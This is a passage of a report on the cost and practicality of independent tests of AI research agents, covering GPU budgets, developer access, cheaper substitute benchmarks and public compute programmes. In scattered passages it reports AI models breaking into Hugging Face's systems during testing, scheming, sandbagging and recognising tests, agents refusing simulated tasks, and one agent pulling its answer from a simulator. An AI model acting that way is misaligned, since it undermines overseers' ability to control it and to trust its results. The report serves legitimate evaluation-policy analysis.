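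Even an evaluator with enough money might get the results too late. One cluster of 512 GPUs would need twelve weeks for the twelve agent runs. Doing them all in one week would take 6,144 GPUs, and few providers could supply that many at short notice. An evaluator who wants only one run, which takes a week, would still pay $1.2 million under a four-week minimum contract. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls at least ninefold a year. Waiting therefore makes the agents cheaper to run, but many more people will be using models with the same abilities by the time the results arrive.

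A rented cluster also needs staff to set up the network and storage, replace faulty nodes and be on call at night, since a stopped training job wastes almost $1,800 an hour. Universities struggle to keep such staff. In *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), an account of expert roundtables, participants complained that companies hire away skilled computing staff and that some departments rely on a single person. A cloud provider can supply part of this support for a higher price.

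### Access to the models

Closed models, such as Claude and GPT, run only on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Outsiders send text to the model and receive its replies through an application programming interface (API). In principle, this is enough for an AI research test, because the agent's tools and its 512 GPUs can be somewhere else. The obstacles are limits on how much an outsider may use the model, and when.

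In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. Several testers often had to share one API connection and soon reached its usage cap, so they could not finish large evaluations in time. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. It cites testing by the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as examples of deeper access. Yet *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, lists the US center among the evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

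Short access windows are a bigger obstacle to a large test than usage caps are. One run of the worked test takes a week, without any rehearsal or repeat, so it cannot fit into a window of a few days. With three weeks, evaluators could run one model three times, but they would have to reserve the cluster before they knew the dates. If the developer then postponed access by a week, the idle GPUs would cost the evaluators $300,000.

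The effect of a cap on token use depends on whether the developer counts tokens that agents reread from their own histories. The agents in the Athanor experiment reread about 720,000 tokens a minute on average but added only about 4,800 new ones. With the same use per training job, the worked test would involve roughly 1.4 million reread tokens a minute, or three times that for three simultaneous runs. A cap that ignores these tokens might never slow the test, but a strict cap that counts them would leave hundreds of GPUs idle while the agents waited for replies.

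Larger budgets would not lengthen the access window. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluations typically happen when a company agrees to them or commissions them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. He attributes the short windows and limited connections to this dependence. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding might not get access to the next model.

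Anyone can buy access to a model after its release and test it for as long as necessary, but by then the developer may have been using it for months. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in whether models deceive their developers, expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies. A company can use such a system to automate the work of researchers, its scarcest resource, without showing competitors what it has. This is an especially serious problem for tests of AI research ability, because developers have the most reason to keep private the models that speed up research the most.

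### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why this access is not enough.

Some of the worst dangers arise while the company is using a model internally, often long before release. A model with harmful goals might start unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo cites an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models acted on their own while OpenAI was still testing their safety, so a test of the final checkpoint would have come after the break-in.

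The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to warning signs. An outsider with only API access cannot examine these. In early 2026, however, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, together with private information about their use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits this access with allowing it to set a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier assessments.

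Apollo's third reason is that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark, which recognised tests at the highest rate Apollo had seen until then.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had made a more detailed case in July. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Apollo argues that a scheming model can pass a test of its final checkpoint only if it picks when to act on those goals well enough to avoid visible misbehaviour, and people cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might not yet meet both conditions, so an evaluator who examined several checkpoints might detect the scheming. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during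 training, but considers it likely. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers to allow them.

Outside evaluators need earlier checkpoints less for testing research ability than for finding hidden goals. Skill, unlike a hidden goal, usually grows as training continues, so the final checkpoint should give a fair idea of how good the model became. But the company's research may speed up as soon as its staff start using an earlier checkpoint, and outsiders who wait for the final one will learn of the speed-up late. A model that recognised the test might also deliberately underperform, which a comparison with earlier checkpoints could reveal. Running the worked test on four checkpoints would cost as much as testing four models.

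Developers have begun to share more than the final version of a model with outside evaluators. Apollo Research could compare GPT-5.5 with earlier checkpoints in its April 2026 assessment. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the heads of leading companies have since committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents.

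### Code, data and training records

How to interpret the worked test's result depends on which recipe the agents start from. They can improve a public recipe just by adding published techniques it lacks. A frontier developer has probably tried the well-known techniques already, so an agent working on its recipe would have to find something new, or at least something that works at the developer's scale. Athanor's agents relied mostly on familiar methods, so their success is weak evidence that they could improve the best private recipe.

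A realistic test would also need the developer's data, cluster software and records of past experiments. The developer's researchers can look up which ideas have failed, how a change behaved at several sizes and what went wrong in earlier training runs. Evaluators could use the same records to set a standard. For example, they could give an agent only the results available on a certain date and compare its next experiments with those the company's researchers chose.

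Developers treat all this information as trade secrets, which Apollo Research divides into two types. Some information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk, so a developer can protect it by limiting how much leaves its computers. Other information, such as a model's design or the details of a training method, fits into a few sentences. Once evaluators have read it, security systems can no longer protect it, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

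An AI research test would reveal many secrets of the second type. The agent reads the recipe, discusses it in its reasoning and changes it, so the transcript of almost every run would contain details that competitors want. An evaluator has to read some of these transcripts to check for cheating. More funding would not make an evaluator safer to trust with these details, so most proposals rely on security measures and contracts.

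Outside evaluators also lack experience. Apollo points out that its own proposal faces this problem, because outsiders cannot develop a method without companies' training records, and companies have little reason to share those records until the outsiders have a proven method.

Developers also keep most of their own AI research tests private and publish scores without the tasks. They have some good reasons for this, since tasks taken from a company's daily work contain its code, and a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the skill. The tests that developers do release, such as OpenAI's MLE-bench and PaperBench, tend to use public material. Outsiders cannot check a developer's score on a private test or find out how another company's model would do on it.

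### Staff

In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder called hiring the central constraint on the organisation's work. METR has to judge companies' arguments about the safety of their models, and those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the models were trained. It therefore needs people who could work for the companies instead, and has to compete with pay that the post called "skyrocketing". Fundraising limited how many people it could recruit.

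Hiring has since become easier. In its report for March to June 2026, METR says strong interest from candidates and generous donors allowed it to recruit researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. Its website now lists 25 technical staff. The budget for the worked test assumes four engineers for three months, about a sixth of that team. Inside assessments also require many people. The OpenAI project announced in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes six of Apollo's staff for four months, twice the working time budgeted for the worked test.

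Money helps more here than with secrets or access, but evaluators cannot take it from everyone. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. In the earlier forum post, it was still open to gifts from individual employees, subject to conditions. The stricter rule protects METR's independence but excludes many wealthy people who know the subject well.

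Specialised experience is harder to buy. Few universities can give one project hundreds of GPUs, so most people who have kept a training job of that size running probably learned to do it in industry. Better software reduces some of the work. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud, and other organisations, including at least one government unit, can use it. But an evaluator using Hawk would still need engineers for the multi-node training inside each run of the worked test.

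### What free tokens, access programmes and open models solve

Some evidence suggests that computing power matters less to good research than academics' complaints imply. *Resource Democratization* reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. Among the language-processing papers studied in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, the 20 per cent with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the total computing power in 2020–2023 but received 27 to 32 per cent of the citations.

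However, these findings are weak evidence about large AI research tests, because researchers choose projects they can carry out, and those who would need 500 GPUs have often moved to another question. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in the fields that use the most computing. Ingenious researchers can produce an influential paper with four GPUs, but they can't use those four to test how an agent manages 512.

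Developers also give evaluators free use of their models. METR receives "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In *Financial Transparency*, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, values a March 2026 donation of OpenAI subscriptions and coding tools at $120,000. Such help can cover most of the cost of a test like PaperBench, but it would cover at most about a tenth of a run in the worked test, where GPUs are the main expense.

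Donated tokens also leave the developer in control. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the period it covers, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

Access programmes for academics offer AI companies' released products to people who want to use AI in their research. *After the Award* (2026), on academics' access to frontier AI, cites Anthropic's Claude Team plan for scientists and OpenAI's ChatGPT for academic researchers. These programmes can help a university group build and debug an AI research test, but they do not provide early access to an unreleased model.

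Open-weight models remove more of the problem. Anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own computers. Academics already rely heavily on these models, and Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open Llama models were the most used in the papers they studied. An evaluator can run the worked test without permission or a deadline, return to exactly the same version a year later, and publish every transcript. Running the agents' model on one additional node would add about $4,700 to the week's cost, although the largest open models need more than one node.

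Open models also let evaluators find flaws in the task and measure how much results vary by chance before they use their limited time with a closed model. But their scores apply only to the models tested. An evaluator who wants to know whether a developer's newest closed model can manage 512 GPUs still needs access to that model, and only the developer can grant it before release.

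## Cheaper substitutes and what they miss

Evaluators who cannot get a cluster can still test some of the skills the worked test requires. They can run fewer tasks, grade code without running it, replay experiments others have already paid for, test a model's judgement separately from its engineering, or predict the result of a large run from small ones. Most of these methods cost far less than $300,000 a run, but each leaves out a different part of the research.

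### Fewer tasks

According to the EvalEval Coalition's article on evaluation costs, evaluators can shrink static tests, in which a model answers a fixed list of questions, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in much the same order. Tests of agents shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, and training-in-the-loop tests hardly shrink at all.

A static test often has thousands of short questions, many of which measure much the same thing. If a model would answer a share p of the questions correctly, its score on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 70 per cent right, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 questions and 4.6 points with 100, so the smaller test can still tell a strong model from a weak one. Evaluators can improve on random selection by using earlier models' results. They drop the questions that every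 model got right or every model got wrong, since these cannot affect a ranking, and keep the ones that best predict the full score.

Agent tests usually start with dozens of tasks, and each task draws on many skills, so there are fewer near-duplicates to remove. Training-in-the-loop tests often have even fewer tasks. RE-Bench has seven, and the worked test has one. Dropping tasks reduces the number of training runs but not the price of each, so it does not help an evaluator who cannot afford even one run on 512 GPUs.

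Choosing tasks by price can also distort the result. Li and colleagues used 36 tasks in four families. Puzzles were the cheapest on average, and tasks in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs directly, were the most expensive. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.150 on the puzzles and 0.403 on the CUDA tasks, so the expensive tasks separated the models much more clearly. An evaluator who kept only the puzzles would have ranked GLM-5.2 narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which led in the other three families and overall.

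### Grading code without running it

OpenAI's PaperBench has three kinds of grading criteria: whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results match the paper's. A lighter version called Code-Dev keeps only the criteria about writing code, so the agent needs no GPU. Grading with o3-mini costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. But code that looks right may crash or produce the wrong result. OpenAI found only a weak correlation between scores on the two versions.

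In a version of the worked test without training runs, agents would only submit an improved pretraining recipe. A grader could check whether the recipe correctly implements a known technique, but couldn't tell from reading it whether the trained model would be better. The worked test includes 1,536 small experiments for this reason.

Writing working code may also be the part of small-scale research on which current models differ least. Li and colleagues gave seven models execution scores based on how reliably their changes ran and produced correct output, and these ranged from 0.880 to 0.967 out of 1. Scores for how quickly the models found a strong solution varied more, from 0.473 to 0.612. Grading code alone would therefore mostly measure a skill that all seven models do well on.

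### Replaying recorded experiments

Some tests of research skill need no new experiments, because someone has already run every experiment an agent might try. NAS-Bench-101, for example, stores the accuracy and training time of many small neural networks, so a program searching for good designs can look up a result instead of training a network. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to agents that write and launch their own jobs.

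In ComputeWise, the agent receives a one-paragraph brief, scripts, data and a machine that appears to contain four H100s, or eight in one of the nine tasks. The GPUs are simulated. When the agent launches a job, its script starts normally and loads its data on a CPU. When the script reaches the GPU work, modified software looks for a stored run with the same script and settings. If it finds one, the job takes as long as the original did and returns the original's numbers, and the agent can watch the loss fall and stop the job early. If the agent has changed the script so much that nothing matches, the job either runs slowly on the CPU or stops with an error.

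The stored results also fix the correct answer to each task in advance, so agents can be compared on how long they take to reach it. Pakhomov and colleagues divide this time by the time a careful schedule of jobs would take on the same GPUs. They measure elapsed time rather than GPU use because reserved GPUs cost the same whether they are busy or idle.

In one task, the agent must choose among nine optimisers, which are methods for turning a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. An optimiser passes if training takes at most 25 per cent longer than with the baseline and the loss after 1,000 steps is at least 0.005 lower. The task's files include 50 possible training runs, which would use 70.6 GPU-hours in total. Within the first half-hour of training, it is clear that eight of the nine optimisers cannot pass. An engineer who stopped those eight and finished only the runs that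 still mattered would need 4.0 hours.

Claude Opus 5.5 trained every optimiser to the end and took 19.0 hours. Its answer was right, and the GPUs were busy 93 per cent of the time, so the usual measure of efficiency would have shown hardly any waste. The tokens cost about $2, while the GPU time would have cost about $520 on real hardware at $6.88 per GPU-hour. At the $3.49 used for the worked test, it would have cost about $265, still more than a hundred times the cost of the tokens.

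The 4.0-hour schedule is an unfair standard because it relies on knowing which optimiser will pass. Pakhomov and colleagues also calculated a more generous one, in which every optimiser is run all five times but each run stops as soon as the result is clear from its log. That takes 6.5 hours, and Opus 5.5 still needed about three times as long.

Across all nine tasks, eight models used 52 per cent of their GPU time for work that the answer required and 22 per cent for unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the remaining 26 per cent. The typical run took 1.44 times as long as the careful schedule, and about one in four runs took at least twice as long.

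Much of the idle time came from starting a long job too late. Three tasks require a table of results in which one evaluation takes 8.1 hours, far longer than any other. The agent does not have this information in advance, but could get it from a brief trial of each evaluation. In 32 of 38 runs, the agent started the long evaluation more than an hour into the task, and most of the GPUs then finished their work and were idle until it ended.

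Simple instructions did not solve the problem. When the researchers told two models to keep every GPU busy, the share of unneeded work rose from 21 to 26 per cent, partly because the agents launched more of the available jobs. A scaffold that required a plan worked better. Before launching any jobs, the agent had to state what each was for and which early results would make others unnecessary. A program then started and stopped the jobs, and called the agent only when a result needed judgement. Across five models, the scaffold removed 82 per cent of the extra time, although the researchers had tuned it on the same nine tasks.

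Replay made hundreds of runs affordable, which made it possible to compare these approaches. Repeating runs also showed how much results vary by chance. In three runs of a task about filtering training data, Opus 5.5 carried out the same 16 training jobs each time, but the fastest run occupied the GPUs for 1.74 hours and the slowest for 3.68.

Pakhomov and colleagues screened 28 realistic designs and kept nine in which waste was common and survived simple fixes, so the 52 per cent figure does not estimate how efficiently agents normally use GPUs. They did not test human researchers, who might also have trained every optimiser to the end. The agents worked on simulated GPUs. When the researchers reran 194 of the stored jobs on real H200s, the results mostly matched, but a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, changed the correct answer to one task. Three runs ended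 when the agent concluded that the GPUs were not real and refused to continue, and in another run the agent obtained the answer from the simulator itself.

An evaluator could build a similar library for the worked test. The small experiments and confirmation runs use 61,440 GPU-hours, and recording that many GPU-hours of runs would have a one-time cost of about $214,000. Any number of agents could then use the library for little more than the price of their tokens. Each agent would still need days, because replayed jobs take as long as real ones.

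But the agents could choose only from experiments that somebody had already thought of. Eleven changes that can each be on or off give 2,048 possible combinations, which is more than the total number of small experiments in the worked test, and an agent with a new idea would find no record of it. ComputeWise also covers only jobs that run on a single GPU, so it cannot show whether an agent can keep 512 GPUs working on one model or recover when a node fails.

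Other software, called emulators, predicts how long a job would take on hardware that the user does not have. An agent could use an emulator to practise arranging a large training job. However, Pakhomov and colleagues point out that emulators reproduce a job's timing without computing its results, so the agent would have no training losses to help it decide what to try next.

### Testing judgement apart from engineering

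*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight open-ended AI research tasks to test how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it carries them out. The model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent does the engineering, so a better result reflects better choices of experiments rather than better programming.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. This is a demanding standard because the best attempts on the eight tasks may come from different people. Models' efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

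The same model wasted most of its GPU time on the optimiser task in ComputeWise, but this does not contradict the TasteVal result. TasteVal compares the model with people, whereas ComputeWise compares it with a calculated schedule on tasks selected for waste. The ComputeWise briefs also do not mention time, so an agent may reasonably finish all the runs in its files. A model could therefore be better than experts at choosing informative experiments and still be careless about when to stop them.

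In the first round of experiments in the worked test, an efficiency of 2.3 would let 36,864 GPU-hours achieve as much as about 85,000 GPU-hours directed by the best experts. The advantage might not carry over to the 32 confirmation runs, where gains can fade as the model grows.

Judgement and engineering are also hard to separate on a large cluster. An agent has to understand both to tell whether a training problem comes from a faulty node or an unstable recipe. A test that gives all the engineering to another agent leaves out much of this work.

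Li and colleagues separated the skills without adding any runs, by scoring different parts of the same attempt. Besides execution, they measured two others:

- Solution framing is high if the agent reaches a strong result early. It depends on the best score found so far at several points in the run.
- Feedback control is high if the agent keeps its best result until the end and recovers quickly after a change that makes things worse.

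GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar overall scores (0.663 and 0.652) and the same framing score. GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini at feedback control (0.920 against 0.858). The seven agents together had their highest execution score (0.985) but their lowest feedback control score (0.743) on tasks that involved developing models. On these tasks, they could easily make changes that ran but had trouble keeping their improvements.

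This extra detail costs almost nothing, since software calculates the scores from records the run produces anyway. Evaluators could use the same method in the worked test. But runs of two to twelve hours are too short to show how an agent reacts to a failure on the sixth day.

Another inexpensive method measures how much a model helps people. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

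Random assignment makes this pilot better evidence than people's own estimates of how much faster they work. But the pilot compared two models with each other, not with working without AI. It also used a single task and always had a person in charge, so it cannot show how a team of agents would manage a cluster alone.

### Extrapolating from smaller token budgets

Evaluators could also run a test at several small budgets and extend the trend to a large one. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how this works for token budgets. Researchers gave agents large budgets on tests in several fields, including cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics, and plotted the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used.

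In many fields, performance kept improving as the token budget grew. On software engineering tests, it improved by about 25 per cent when the budget rose from one million to ten million tokens. About 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when an agent had at least ten million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. On HealthBench, a medical test, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

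A small token budget can also make AI progress look slower than it is. The institute calculated each model's 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. For the strongest models on narrow cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper when measured with 50 million tokens.

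The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a person would need, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. Predictions for much longer tasks are very uncertain. The formula gives a 13- to 40-fold increase in tokens from one hour of work to a 40-hour week, but AISI's rounded examples (millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's) differ by a factor of about a thousand.

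AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones but still lists this as an open question. It is also working on a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, that score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Would the curves extend to larger clusters?

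An evaluator could try the same approach with hardware by running smaller versions of the worked test on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nodes for a week each. The five runs would use 41,664 GPU-hours and cost about $145,000, roughly half the price of a single run on 64 nodes. The evaluator would then have to extrapolate the curve by a factor of four, from 16 nodes to 64.

Token curves are easier to extend than node curves because a long run includes every shorter one. An agent with 50 million tokens passes the 2.5 million mark while working on the same task with the same tools. A run on 64 nodes does not include a run on one node, because the agent has to plan many more experiments at once from the beginning, and joint training across several nodes requires skills that a single-node run never tests.

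Interruptions also become more common on larger clusters. At the rough rate seen in the Athanor campaign, the cloud provider would take back a node about four times during a 36-hour final run on 16 nodes and about 17 times on 64. An agent that copes well with four interruptions may not finish in time with 17.

The recipe may also behave differently at a smaller scale. On 16 nodes, the final run would have a quarter of the compute and train a model of about 7.5 billion parameters instead of 15 billion. The evaluator could not tell how much of the gain would remain at full size.

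Feedback on a large cluster is also slow and expensive. The final run in the worked test lasts 36 hours and happens only once, and more tokens may help least in that kind of situation. A smooth curve from one to 16 nodes would be useful evidence, especially if it had already begun to flatten, but confirming the prediction would still require a full-size run.

### Longer tasks and work that is hard to check

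METR has instead extended its tests to tasks that take people longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November, presented results for publicly available models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, and its original chart showed that the length of task models could complete doubled every four months.

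Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take much longer. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. The scale measures how much human time a task takes, not how much hardware it needs. A programming task could take a person weeks without using a GPU, while a researcher can start a job on 512 GPUs in a few minutes. Success on METR's longest tasks is therefore good evidence that agents can keep working towards a goal, but weak evidence that they can manage a large cluster.

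The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement and have no automatic check. In one, they designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

These results are a reason to be cautious about the high scores in *TasteVal*. Choosing the next experiment is easier to learn when the experiment soon shows whether the choice was good. Designing a useful evaluation, or choosing a research direction that will lead to good results in a year, gives no such quick feedback. The worked test falls between these cases, because its final loss is easy to measure but the agents learn it too late to try again.

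An evaluator can combine several of these methods, for example by using recorded experiments to measure waste and a few small clusters to look for trends. The table lists the question each method can answer.

| Substitute | Main saving | Question it can answer | What it leaves out of the worked test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tasks | Number of runs | Which models do better on the same kind of task? | Nothing within a run, but one task cannot be cut further |
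| PaperBench Code-Dev | All GPU time and most grading | Can an agent write code for a described method? | Whether the code works and the model improves |
| ComputeWise | All GPU time after recording | Does an agent waste time on idle GPUs or unneeded jobs? | New ideas, multi-GPU training and hardware faults |
| *TasteVal* | A separate test of engineering | Does a model choose informative experiments? | Engineering on a large cluster |
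| Scores for parts of a run | Extra runs to diagnose failures | Is an agent weaker at finding, building or keeping improvements? | Problems that appear only in longer or larger runs |
| METR's uplift pilot | Large experiments | How much faster do people work with one model than with another? | Agents working without people |
| Token-budget curves | Runs at the largest budgets | Is an agent's score limited by its token budget? | The effect of more GPUs |
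| Runs on 1 to 16 nodes | About half the cost of one full run | How do results change as a small cluster grows? | Problems that begin above 16 nodes |
| METR's longer and open-ended tasks | Large experiments | Can an agent do long projects, or work that is hard to check? | Managing scarce GPU time |

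## Shared computing for evaluators

Few evaluators need 512 GPUs all year, so several could share a cluster that none could afford alone. Governments already run shared clusters for researchers, and a few have enough GPUs in one place for the worked test. But the operators set these clusters up for many users with small or medium-sized jobs, so it is hard to accommodate an evaluator who needs hundreds of GPUs for a week on dates that depend on a developer's release plans.

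### What the host would have to supply

In the worked test, the agents plan their week around 64 joined nodes, so the host has to reserve the nodes as a block. If the agents had to submit each training job to a public queue, their results would depend partly on how busy the cluster was that week.

The host also has to keep the agents separate from other users. An agent with a shell on 64 nodes could fill the shared storage by accident or attack other systems, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Other users must not be able to read the task or slow down the network. The test therefore needs its own section of the network, its own accounts, and storage for transcripts and scores that the agents cannot alter.

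If the agents run on a closed model, the cluster also needs an outside connection. The safest kind is a relay that forwards requests to the developer's API and blocks all other traffic. The relay can also keep a copy of every request and reply, which evaluators can compare with the agent's account of what it did.

The test needs a moderate amount of fast storage. The final run trains a 15-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.2 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. At 16 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint is 240 gigabytes. Saving one checkpoint for each small experiment and confirmation run, plus one for every hour of the final run, takes about 22 terabytes. At a write speed of two gigabytes a second, each save in the final run takes two minutes, and all 512 GPUs may sit idle until it finishes.

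Task software is the easiest resource for evaluators to share, because copying it is free. AISI has published Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of the software it uses for its own tests. Whoever hosts the shared computers would still need staff who can replace a failed node at night and someone with the authority to stop a misbehaving agent.

### The US National AI Research Resource

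The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers, data and AI models that belong to companies and government-funded centres. The National Science Foundation has led it since its pilot began in January 2024. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing, puts NAIRR's total capacity at about 5,000 H100s.

Those GPUs are at many sites, however, and the worked test needs 512 in one place. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five government-funded systems with GPUs of the H100's class. Only Vista, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, is large enough, with 608. DeltaAI, in Illinois, has 456, and the other three have between 80 and 136 each. One run of the worked test would use 84 per cent of Vista's GPUs for a week, and the complete evaluation would use them for almost 17 weeks.

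The NAIRR Pilot's written rules allow evaluators to request computing for large-scale tests. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, requests have no fixed upper limit, but applicants must fund staff and other research costs themselves. Universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and small businesses with federal grants can apply if they work in the United States. Dahan and colleagues give benchmarking existing models as an example of a suitable project.

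Reviewers also ask whether a team has worked at a similar scale before, and few evaluators have. They could gain some experience by rehearsing on a few nodes with a start-up allocation, which lasts up to three months and takes no more than two weeks to review.

For a full project, NAIRR announces awards within three months of the application, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. An evaluator who has only a few weeks with an unreleased model cannot wait that long. Evaluators also cannot easily apply in advance and save the computing hours, because NAIRR tells applicants to apply when they are ready to start immediately.

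NAIRR also offers model services contributed by companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, so an evaluator could in principle get both the GPUs and the agents' tokens from the same programme. However, the committee that matches projects to resources includes representatives of every provider, and applicants can keep a proposal from the companies only if they request only government-funded resources. An evaluator who wanted free access to a closed model might therefore have to show its developer the plan for the test.

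Another condition is that researchers publish the products of their work. This suits evaluators who want others to check their results, but the worked test uses private text to score the final models, so the evaluators would need permission to withhold that text until they stop using the test.

NAIRR has supported simpler evaluations. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes KnotGym, a Cornell project that used NAIRR's computers to train AI models and test how well they tie and untie simulated knots. Another project tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights no tests of AI research ability.

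The programme is now becoming permanent. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes as the programme's coordinating body. The centre will run a single national portal, support users and coordinate the providers. The award should help with the operators and support staff listed above, but it funds services rather than a new cluster. It averages $7 million a year for a programme that reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

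Donations can add a lot of computing time. The cloud company Voltage Park promised NAIRR one million H100-hours, according to NSF. That would cover eleven of the twelve runs of the worked test that an evaluator needs to test four models three times each, but NSF intends the hours for projects across science, engineering, health and climate.

### Isambard-AI and the British programme

The worked test would use about a tenth of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The machine is part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which provides computing time to projects that take place in the UK. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists Isambard-AI as having 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's class. Nearly all of the chips are in nodes of four, so the test would need 128 nodes.

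*Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, from BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine, describes three ways to get computing time from UKRI, the national research funder.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Compared with the tests in earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | three times Athanor's campaign, or an eighth of one run of the worked test |
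| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized organisations | up to 20,000 | 3 months | less than a quarter of one run |
| AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | up to 16 runs |

The Gateway route is the most useful to evaluators right now. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists benchmarking among the route's purposes, and researchers can apply at any time. A British university could use it to repeat the Athanor campaign without paying for GPUs, but would still have to pay for the agents' tokens, which cost about $1,100 in the original.

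Only the Open Access route could support the worked test, but its upper limit of 1.4 million GPU-hours is about 41,000 short of the complete evaluation. The evaluators would have to do without the full rehearsal or find the remaining hours elsewhere. At that limit, the project would use more than a sixth of the 8 million hours available to all applicants in 2026. UKRI stopped taking applications on 17 July, and the earliest projects could start on 24 August, just over five weeks later.

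According to the *AI open access call*, applicants review one another's proposals. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers, partly by lottery where there is not enough time for all of them. It makes the final decision with the government department responsible for science. The priorities include fusion, medicine, materials and AI for scientific discovery. The last covers "exploring AI-assisted workflows", so a test of AI agents that do research might qualify. AI companies can also apply, so a developer could end up reviewing an evaluator's proposal.

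When a small non-academic organisation, such as a nonprofit evaluator, applies for industrial research, UKRI lets the computing make up at most 70 per cent of the project's total eligible costs, and the organisation has to fund the rest. If UKRI valued one run of the worked test at $300,000, the evaluator would need to spend about $129,000 of its own money on staff and other eligible items.

The rules on running jobs cause more trouble than the number of GPUs. BriCS's *Job scheduling* limits ordinary jobs to 24 hours, because longer jobs lengthen the queue and delay security updates. The final run in the worked test takes 36 hours, so the agents would have to stop at a checkpoint and submit a second job, which could start only when 128 nodes were free. If that job waited six hours, the agents would lose a sixth of their final training time. The system also rejects new submissions from any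 user who already has 512 jobs running or waiting.

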